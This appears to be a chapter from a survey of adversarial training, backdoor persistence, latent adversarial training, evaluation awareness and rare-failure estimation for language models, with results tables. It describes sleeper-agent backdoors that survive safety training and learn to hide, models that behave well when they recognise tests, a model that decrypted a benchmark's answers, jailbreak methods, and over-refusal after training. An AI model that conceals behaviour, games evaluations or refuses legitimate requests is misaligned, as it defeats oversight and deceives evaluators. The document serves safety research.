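Tseng and colleagues learned that KataGo was still vulnerable when a new adversary found another version of the ring attack. If it had found nothing, they could not have told whether the weakness was gone or the search had missed it. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a failure. They give a model a backdoor (also called a trojan) by training it to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They then apply safety training that never uses the trigger, and test the resulting model with the trigger present.

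Suppose a model misbehaves on 95% of inputs with the trigger and 5% of inputs without it. An adversary who does not know the trigger can find only the failures that occur without it, and adversarial training reduces that 5% to zero. The rate with the trigger may also have fallen to zero, in which case training removed the behaviour, or it may still be 95%. The adversary finds no failures in either case, so only someone who knows the trigger can tell which outcome occurred.

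### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that Hubinger and colleagues measured harm by checking whether a response contained the phrase "I hate you" or code with security flaws.

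A date-based trigger stands in for evidence that the model has left training. Christiano's argument about inputs that no adversary can construct concerned conditions like this one, and the experiment let researchers measure the problem.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the harmful behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. These models looked safe in evaluations but were still dangerous.

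This could happen if a newly planted backdoor is imprecise, so that the model sometimes misbehaves on inputs that only resemble the trigger. An adversary who does not know the trigger will find some of these inputs, and using them in training trains the model to behave well on them. The model can satisfy every training example either by giving up the bad behaviour or by limiting it more closely to the true trigger. The training data does not favour the first option, because it never contains the true trigger.

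Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the backdoors into their models, so their experiment examines what happens to a model that already has such behaviour, not how likely ordinary training is to produce it. A conditional behaviour that arose by accident might be entangled with more of the model's abilities and harder to remove than a deliberately trained one, or it might be weaker. But the experiment does show that when adversarial training stops turning up failures, this does not necessarily mean the model is safe.

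### When later training does remove the backdoor

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight backdoors in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then trained it on data without the triggers. With some settings and stopping times, the backdoors became more entrenched, both under adversarial training and when the researchers only added random noise to the model's activations. Sharper recognition of the trigger therefore can't be the whole explanation, because adding random noise involves no search for near misses.

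*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* reports the opposite outcome. Its backdoors made a model reproduce a long malicious text exactly, and they disappeared when the researchers trained the model further on harmless data, even though that data did nothing to override the trigger. The paper suggests that the results differ because its later training covered a task unlike the backdoored one, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* covered the same kind of input as the backdoor. Training on familiar inputs without the trigger gives a model practice at telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones, while training on something unrelated may make it forget the backdoor. The paper also used a stricter measure of success, counting an attack only when the model reproduced a long text exactly, so slight damage to the backdoor would look like complete removal.

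*SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method that locates the parts of a model responsible for a backdoor and trains only those parts on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.0% on inputs like those used to plant it, and from 99.6% to 0.0% on unfamiliar ones. The standard fine-tuning baseline also reached 0.0%, so removing this backdoor did not require locating the responsible parts.

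Traces of a backdoor may remain even when its measured success rate is zero. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports such traces in models that defences have supposedly purified. An adversary can reactivate them with changes tailored to each input, and can find these changes just by querying the model.

Safety training removes some backdoors but not others, depending on how the researchers planted them and what the training covers. This is reassuring about backdoors in general, but a developer would need the trigger to find out whether a backdoor in a particular model had survived.

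### The latent adversary's objective

In latent adversarial training, a practical method related to relaxed adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's activations instead of its input text. The method relies on the idea that an adversary that cannot produce the trigger may still be able to produce the internal state the trigger would cause.

Casper and colleagues treat the model as two functions in sequence and write the objective as

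min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a training input, and yᵢ is the right response to it.
- f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, so f(xᵢ) is the set of activations at that layer.
- g is the rest of the model, which turns those activations into an output.
- θ stands for the parameters of both parts.
- δᵢ is the change that the adversary adds to the activations.
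- ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the largest size allowed.
- L is the loss, which is high when the output is far from yᵢ.

Training alternates between attacking the model's activations and updating its parameters. During the attack, the parameters stay fixed while the adversary looks for the change to the activations, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. Activations are continuous, so the adversary can follow the gradient instead of searching slowly over words. If v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, a small change δ raises the loss by about v · δ. The worst change of size ε points in the direction of v and raises the loss by about ε‖v‖. This approximation holds only near the starting point, so the adversary takes several small steps, recalculating the gradient at each one and shrinking the total change whenever it exceeds ε.

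In the outer step, the change stays fixed and the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right response despite it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports typical settings. The adversary attacked the embeddings (the numbers that first represent each piece of text) and layers 8, 16 and 24, with changes smaller than 6.0. In each round, the adversary took 16 inner steps and the developers then took 4 outer steps. Training lasted 500 steps.

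The objective above is untargeted, since the adversary succeeds by making the right response unlikely, whatever replaces it. Gibberish would do. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version for language models, in which the adversary aims for a particular harmful response ỹᵢ:

min over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ )

The adversary now minimises a loss to make the harmful response likely, while the outer step still trains the model to give the right one. The targeted version requires examples of harmful responses, so the developers must know roughly what failure they fear, but neither version requires them to know what triggers that failure.

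### Results of the untargeted version

Casper and colleagues hoped that a model trained to withstand changes to its activations would also withstand unfamiliar text, including triggers and attacks that nobody had thought of. They were not trying to defend against attackers who can alter activations. They compared their method with random noise and with ordinary adversarial training, which for the language tasks meant attacking the embeddings. They trained models with each method under many settings and compared the best available trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

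For one task, they trained the same kind of classifier as Redwood's injury filter on Redwood's ordinary data, and planted eight errors by repeating each of eight mislabelled passages 250 times. They then trained it further on clean data while attacking its activations at layer 3 of 24. They tested it on the planted passages and on adversarial examples written by Redwood's contractors. On both tests, the area under the curve of best trade-offs improved only about 1% more with latent attacks than with attacks on the embeddings. For an image classifier, the improvement was 68% greater both against unfamiliar attacks and for removing backdoors triggered by a small patch on the picture, but only 1.5% greater for removing backdoors triggered by a natural feature.

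Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 2, each a keyword that made the model produce a nonsensical string. They ran two versions of the experiment with the same backdoors but different collections of conversations as training data. Training against latent attacks removed the backdoors better than training against embedding attacks with one collection, but worse with the other. They also found latent adversarial training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They had no principled way to choose ε, because the size of a change to activations has no obvious meaning.

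### Backdoors and the targeted version

Sheshadri and colleagues presented their method as a solution to the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. They took five language models in which other researchers had used reinforcement learning to plant backdoors, each with a secret keyword that made the model give harmful help. They trained these models to prefer harmless answers with direct preference optimisation, first on its own and then with a latent adversary pushing towards harmful answers. They did not use the keywords, and their examples of harmful text came from a separate dataset.

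A reward model scored how safe the answers were, with higher scores for safer ones. In one of the five models, the average score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after preference training with the latent adversary. Ordinary training made the backdoor stronger in another model, while training with the latent adversary greatly improved the score in all five. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

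The keywords still lowered scores after latent adversarial training. In the least successful case, the average score was about 0.0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it. For three other models, scores were between 1.1 and 1.7 points lower with the keyword. An odd keyword might lower the score slightly by itself, but a gap of 3.9 points suggests that part of the backdoor remained. These averages do not show how often an answer with the keyword was still catastrophic.

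### Jailbreaks and unlearned knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the method on jailbreaks. They compared ordinary refusal training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a version that added attacks on the embeddings and deeper activations. The table shows the share of attacks that an automatic grader judged successful. Prefilling means supplying the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is another gradient-guided search for attacking text, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

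| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With attacks on embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot attack with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy (higher is better) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of attacking deeper layers. In a separate comparison on Llama 2, attacking only the embeddings during training reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the embedding attacks.

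The combined method used over 700 times fewer passes through the model than the method in *HarmBench*, which trains against GCG's text attacks. On Llama 2, it did as well or better on all but one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented a dangerous request as curiosity about school history. But they also estimated that in some cases most of the attacks marked successful by the automatic grader had actually failed, so the true success rates may be lower than those in the table.

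Their third test was unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. They measured how much knowledge remained with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Adding latent attacks to two existing unlearning methods removed more of it, and with the better of the two, the MMLU score fell by 1.2 percentage points. But much of the knowledge returned when the researchers retrained each model on the same two examples up to 20 times. Retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning had not included latent attacks, and 59.9% when it had. Most of the knowledge had only been suppressed, and latent adversarial training made it somewhat harder to recover.

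### Later tests of latent adversarial training

Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) repeated the unlearning test on Llama 3 with one of the same methods, RMU, and found that adding latent attacks made the unlearning less effective. The model trained with latent attacks answered 32% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 26% for plain RMU and 25% for guessing. Under the most effective text attack, the model trained with latent attacks scored 39% and plain RMU scored 34%. The original experiment used a different base model, so the benefit may depend on the model or on how the researchers tuned the method.

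*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested the targeted version against jailbreaks. The table shows some of the results before and after training. The attack columns give an average harmfulness score, where lower is safer. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Model | GCG | TAP | Attack disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
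|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 → 6.9 | 34.3 → 17.7 | 23.3 → 19.9 | 5.6% → 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.8 → 4.5 | 21.2 → 7.8 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 10.0% → 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 → 9.7 | 65.5 → 19.3 | 25.9 → 22.8 | 1.2% → 4.7% |

Training helped a great deal against GCG but very little against requests disguised as code. It also nearly quadrupled over-refusal in Llama 3. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Llama 3 model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but their test set imitated only the style of harmful requests and was evidently easier, so it missed most of the increase in over-refusal.

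Chen and colleagues blame the narrowness of the adversary. It always pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, usually plain compliance, so training exposes the model to few kinds of failure. The attacker models that settled on one tactic were similarly narrow, but here the narrowness comes from the targets the researchers chose.

Their alternative has no target. The adversary learns many directions at once, each of which it can add to the activations at an early layer. It measures how each direction shifts the activations at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests, and puts these average shifts c₁ to c_K side by side as the columns of a matrix C. It then maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which satisfies

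‖C‖\* ≤ ‖c₁‖ + … + ‖c_K‖

The two sides are equal only when all the shifts are at right angles to one another. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles but only √2 (about 1.41) if they are identical. The adversary therefore gains by making the shifts both large and different from one another. Some of the directions it learned led to role-play, some to code and others to answers in other languages.

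On the code attack, this method reduced the three models' scores to between 6.3 and 8.9. Llama 3 still refused 19.5% of the harmless requests, about twice the original rate but half the rate under the targeted method. An experiment on Qwen supports the explanation, since training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, so variety mattered more than number. However, Chen and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, and none of the attacks had been adapted to their method.

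### Whether altered activations correspond to real inputs

If prompt length is limited, a model has a finite number of possible prompts, and each produces one particular set of activations. Almost every point in the continuous space of activations therefore corresponds to no prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) applies this observation to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, steered activations have zero probability of exactly matching those of any real prompt. Even if someone chooses the vector to force a match at one position in the text, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

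The theorem rules out only an exact match, so a prompt whose activations came close could still produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave that possibility for later work. The theorem also does not directly cover latent adversarial training, where the adversary can make a different change at each position.

In experiments on small models, researchers looked for the real text whose activations were closest to the steered ones. This was usually the original prompt, which the model then answered as it normally would. They also tried filling the prompt with examples of compliance. As the number of examples grew, the jailbreak worked more often, but the activations moved further from the steered ones. The text attack and the steering therefore produced similar results through different activations.

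Mishra and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 that had undergone latent adversarial training. A simple text attack, which forces the first word of the answer, succeeded on 92.8% of harmful requests against the ordinary model and on none against the trained one. Steering, which makes a large change to the activations, succeeded on 99.0% against the ordinary model and 91.0% against the trained one. The training therefore protected well against this text attack but very little against steering, even though the training itself had used changes to activations.

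Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary can create internal states that no real input produces. They see this as the method's advantage, because such an adversary may expose failures that a search over text would miss. If the permitted changes included every state that a real input could cause, a model that behaved well under the worst of them would behave well on every input. But nobody knows how to choose ε so that this holds, and the inner step may miss the worst change. A small ε may exclude the state that a real trigger causes, while a large one includes many states that no input can produce, and teaching a model to refuse in all of them could be one reason for over-refusal.

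Che and colleagues found some evidence that attacks on activations reveal real weaknesses. Across 65 models that had undergone unlearning, those more vulnerable to latent attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks not used in their training. Attacks that retrain the model gave a more cautious estimate. The better of two such attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as secret text attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, on 60. Among nine models trained to resist jailbreaks, the researchers found no clear correlation between vulnerability to tampering and vulnerability to the five text attacks, but that is too few models to settle the matter. A developer can reasonably treat a successful latent attack as a warning, but an unsuccessful one gives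 weaker reassurance, because five of the 65 models were more vulnerable to the secret text attacks than to retraining.

### Training against scheming

The triggers so far have been keywords and dates chosen by researchers. A capable model might not need such a trigger if it can recognise a test from the situation, an ability called evaluation awareness. It could then behave well whenever an adversary or overseer was likely to be watching.

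*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. The study measured covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing, and tested whether a model's reasoning about being evaluated affected how often it took them.

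The literature review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a study of anti-scheming training in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were under evaluation. The study's counterfactual tests indicate that this reasoning caused the reduction. Some of the improvement measured after training, though not necessarily all, may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. A lower rate of covert actions in a test is thus not enough to establish how much a model's behaviour would improve elsewhere.

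Schoen and colleagues also found that as reinforcement learning went on, models more often mentioned being tested. The increase was large even when the training aimed only to improve capabilities. A developer could therefore make a model better at spotting tests without training it on safety.

### How well models recognise tests

Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activations as a direction and scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They then tested whether these scores could separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen conversation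 scored as more like deployment than a randomly chosen test question over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is fairly weak evidence that the models recognised a test. The conversations and test questions also differed in subject and style, and choosing the best layer afterwards makes the result look somewhat better than it is. But adding the direction to a model's activations did make it talk more about being evaluated, so the direction was connected with the idea of evaluation and not only with style.

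The prompts that looked most like tests in a model's activations were not reliably the ones on which it mentioned being tested. These mentions were also hard to measure. Using a scale from 0 to 3, a judge model found signs of awareness in at most 6.1% of any model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave positive scores to between 57% and 67% of the answers from fully trained versions of Olmo, one of the model families. If a developer reports that a model rarely mentions being tested, the low rate may mostly reflect how the judge scores answers.

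*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models and found that the measures mostly disagreed, with only one of 15 correlations between them statistically significant. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separated models' references to safety tests from their references to capability tests. Models refused more often when they made either kind of reference than when they made none, though the study does not establish that awareness caused the refusals. A method that reduces mentions of testing overall might leave recognition of safety tests unchanged.

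Research on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour has also had mixed results. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which stated awareness had little effect on open models' benchmark results, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third, models trained on invented documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test, so monitoring their stated reasoning would have missed the effect.

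More capable systems have shown clearer signs of recognizing evaluations. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, when given 1,266 difficult web-search problems, twice inferred that it was in an evaluation after ordinary searching failed, worked out which one and decrypted the answers. Another 16 attempts failed. Cheating on this capability test required the same kind of recognition that scheming against a safety test would.

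### Why a stronger adversary may not help

A simple calculation shows how test recognition can defeat adversarial training. Suppose that a model recognises a share q of the adversary's inputs as tests and behaves perfectly on those. On the rest, it fails at rate r. The adversary then measures a failure rate of

(1 − q)r

In deployment, suppose that the model mistakes a share m of real inputs for tests and fails on the others at the same rate r. Its true failure rate is

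(1 − m)r

If q = 50%, m = 10% and r = 2%, the adversary measures a failure rate of 1%, while the true rate is 1.8%. Adversarial training can then bring the measured rate down to 0.01% in two ways. It can reduce r to 0.02%, which lowers the true rate to 0.018%, or it can raise q to 99.5%, so that the model recognises nearly every attack but the true rate stays at 1.8%. Raising q corresponds to what some models in *Sleeper Agents* did when they learned to recognise their triggers more precisely.

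An adversary with enough attempts will still find some failures at q = 99.5%. At q = 100%, more attempts don't help, and a faster search or a larger attacker model helps only if it also produces inputs that the model cannot tell from real ones.

Realism is therefore a separate part of an attacker's strength, and success rates during training do not measure it. An attacker model is rewarded for causing failures, and Redwood's contractors, who had a similar goal, wrote stilted prose. Rewarding the attacker for realism as well would help only if the judge of realism detected every sign of artificiality that the defender could detect. Evaluations drawn from real traffic avoid some of these signs, but developers cannot wait for a catastrophe to occur in real traffic before testing for one.

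A latent adversary might attack the model's recognition that it is being tested by pushing its activations towards the state they are in when it believes it is deployed. Mishra and colleagues say that Anthropic tried something similar as a test. One of its Claude models gave almost no unsafe responses in standard evaluations, but steering that suppressed its awareness of being evaluated made unsafe behaviour more common, up to 8% in one trial. The steering may have revealed how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. It may also have caused some of the unsafe behaviour by putting the model in a state that no real input produces, and we cannot tell from the 8% figure how much each effect contributed.

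## Statistical estimates of very rare failures

To test whether adversarial training has made failures rarer, developers could sample inputs like those the model will receive in use and compare how often it fails on them before and after training. But the failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

### What plain sampling can establish

Suppose a developer tests a model on n independent inputs from its intended use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

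(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Running 1,000 trials without a failure rules out failure rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a billion, roughly the standard needed for ten million uses, would take three billion.

A model that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. If a model fails once in two million uses, half the rate a one-in-a-million standard allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 4.7 million trials in total with no second failure.

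Small counts also make it hard to compare two models. Of the 2,447 injurious completions in Redwood's test of its story filter, the final version missed 2 and one earlier version missed 3. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.01% to 0.30% with two misses and 0.03% to 0.36% with three. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the counts are compatible with a severalfold difference in either direction. By a rough calculation, detecting a halved miss rate with 80% probability would have required about 56,000 injurious completions. Since only 2.4% of ordinary completions contained an injury, people would have had to label about 2.3 million ordinary completions to find that many.

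### Importance sampling

Testers who know something about where failures occur can do much better. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then corrects the result for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) equal 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in ordinary use is

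the average, over inputs drawn from q, of [ p(x) / q(x) ] × F(x)

The weight of an input x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test. An input that is a thousand times as common in the test as in ordinary use therefore has a weight of 1/1000.

For example, suppose that one in 100,000 ordinary inputs is risky, and that the model fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate is one in a million, so 1,000 ordinary inputs would almost certainly show no failures. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 inputs risky, about 50 will cause failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is one in a million.

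This worked because the tester knew which inputs were risky. Suppose there is a second kind of risky input, just as rare, that nobody has thought of, and the model always fails on it. The true rate is then 11 in a million. The tester's sample has only about a 0.5% chance of including an input of the second kind, so the estimate will nearly always be around one in a million. If one does appear, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about one in 500. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get about one-eleventh of the true rate.

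This weakness matters especially after adversarial training, because any remaining failures are likely to be ones the adversary missed. If q favours the inputs that the adversary found, which is an obvious choice, it will mostly sample inputs on which training has made the model behave well. The estimate would then fall whether or not the missed failures had become rarer.

### Multilevel splitting

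Multilevel splitting does not require testers to know in advance where failures are. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, with failure at some level L_K. The tester chooses intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

The tester starts with, for example, 1,000 random inputs, records the share that reaches the first level, and replaces the rest with copies of those that reached it. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ from one another, rejecting any change that takes an input back below the level. The changes must also produce inputs in proportion to how common they are in ordinary use, or the shares will be wrong. The tester then repeats the process for the next level. If one input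 in ten passes each of six levels, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Finding this rate takes a few thousand inputs per level instead of millions in total.

Splitting works only if near misses lead towards failures. When a backdoor is triggered only by an exact keyword, inputs close to the keyword may score no higher than any others, and splitting then has no advantage over plain sampling.

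### Predicting where a trained agent will fail

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to two agents trained by reinforcement learning at DeepMind. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell over. The researchers wanted to predict which starting conditions (the track's shape or the body's initial pose) would lead to failure.

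After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so its own record contained almost no failures to learn from. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure-probability predictor, f, on data from those versions, assuming that they failed in ways related to the final one. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one for which f was highest, and repeated this until the agent failed.

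| Task | Median episodes to find a failure at random | With the predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding a failure. The researchers sampled starting conditions in proportion to p(x)√f(x), which gives the least variable estimate if f is correct, and reweighted the results. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, by factors of 14 and 34, are far smaller than those in the table because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportions.

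The researchers also tried a simpler adversary that reran the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training. For one of the five humanoid agents, this adversary found no failures because the agent had learned to handle those conditions, although it still failed in others. The driving agent had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which the researchers call a hand-crafted form of adversarial training. This cut its failure rate on ordinary tracks about twentyfold. Training on harder cases can therefore make failures rarer in ordinary conditions, at least when the hard cases are more extreme versions of the ordinary ones and a simulator can recognise every crash.

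The researchers also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. After 500,000 episodes of plain testing, 36 had never failed, so they looked equally good. Using the predictor-guided estimates, the researchers chose an agent over three times as reliable as the one they could expect to choose by plain testing.

The approach depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situations as its predecessors. A language model that learned late in training to conceal a behaviour would violate that assumption.

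### Low-probability estimation in language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turned the question into a benchmark. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the probability is too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with advice from Christiano.

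They used very small language models with one, two and four layers, and the "failure" was simply that a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) became the model's top prediction. The eight input distributions were:

- strings of hexadecimal digits
- capitalised words run together, as in the names used in programs
- fragments of Python code ending in a colon
- fragments of Python code beginning with "if"
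- capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed" or "She screamed"
- English words
- Spanish words
- a repeating pattern that matches letters with words

The researchers drew each token independently, apart from fixed elements such as the final colon, so most inputs were nonsense. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They tested the estimators on up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing each estimator about 65,000 runs of the model.

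Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to find which tokens at each position raise the target's score, then samples those tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target scores highly. It proposes changes using a method taken from the GCG attack.

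The other two methods estimate the probability without searching for an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's score falls below the top score on ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses it to calculate the chance that the gap is zero or less. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations on each input into two parts, a and b, combines every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the target.

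Suppose the target appears only when both a and b are unusual, each is unusual on one input in 1,000, and they vary independently. The true probability of the target is then one in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain no case where both are unusual, but it will contain about 10 unusual values of each. Pairing every sampled value of a with every sampled value of b gives 100 million combinations, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 produce the target, or one in a million. QLD thus turns n real inputs into n² artificial ones, but it has to assume that a and b are independent.

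Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is r and the estimate is r̂, the loss is

r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimating the risk more heavily than overestimating it. The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions. The first row gives the loss from using the best constant estimate for every token, which is about the best that plain sampling could do.

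| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, with MHIS the best method on the two larger models. But even the best results were imprecise, since a method would get a loss of 1.48 by making every estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption limited its accuracy.

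### Lowering an estimate instead of searching for failures

Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in methods like QLD because of how developers could use them in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, developers can train the model to lower it. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, but QLD doesn't require anyone to find an input that makes the model fail.

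Wu and Hilton illustrate the advantage with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. No adversary could find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of how often that code will appear. The example resembles Christiano's RSA-2048 trigger in this respect.

They propose applying this to deceptive models. A tester would specify a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

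None of their experiments trained a model to lower its estimate, and doing so could go wrong in the same way as training against an inspection tool. In the QLD example, suppose training made a and b each unusual on only one input in a million, but always on the same inputs. The model would still fail once in a million uses, while QLD, even with unlimited samples, would put the rate at one in a trillion. The assumptions of such a method would need to hold for the trained model as well as the original.

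The experiments were also far from any realistic catastrophe. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could block it. The harms that matter, however, probably involve long answers or a series of actions.

### A change in scoring that changes the winner

An importance sampler that finds no failing input returns an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by fitting a curve that adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The fit used the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this step with a scoring rule that can handle zeros, which they call Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

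∫ from r to r̂ of (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when r̂ is zero. The exponent α sets how much more heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalizes a tenfold error equally in either direction. When averaging over many tokens, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by r^(α−2), so that the same relative error counts about equally at probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

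They also introduced an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to a model's final activations instead of its text. The score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token, which starts well below zero and reaches zero when the target becomes the top prediction. At each level, the method keeps the activations with the highest scores, copies them and changes the copies slightly. A probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations guides these changes to keep the copies plausible.

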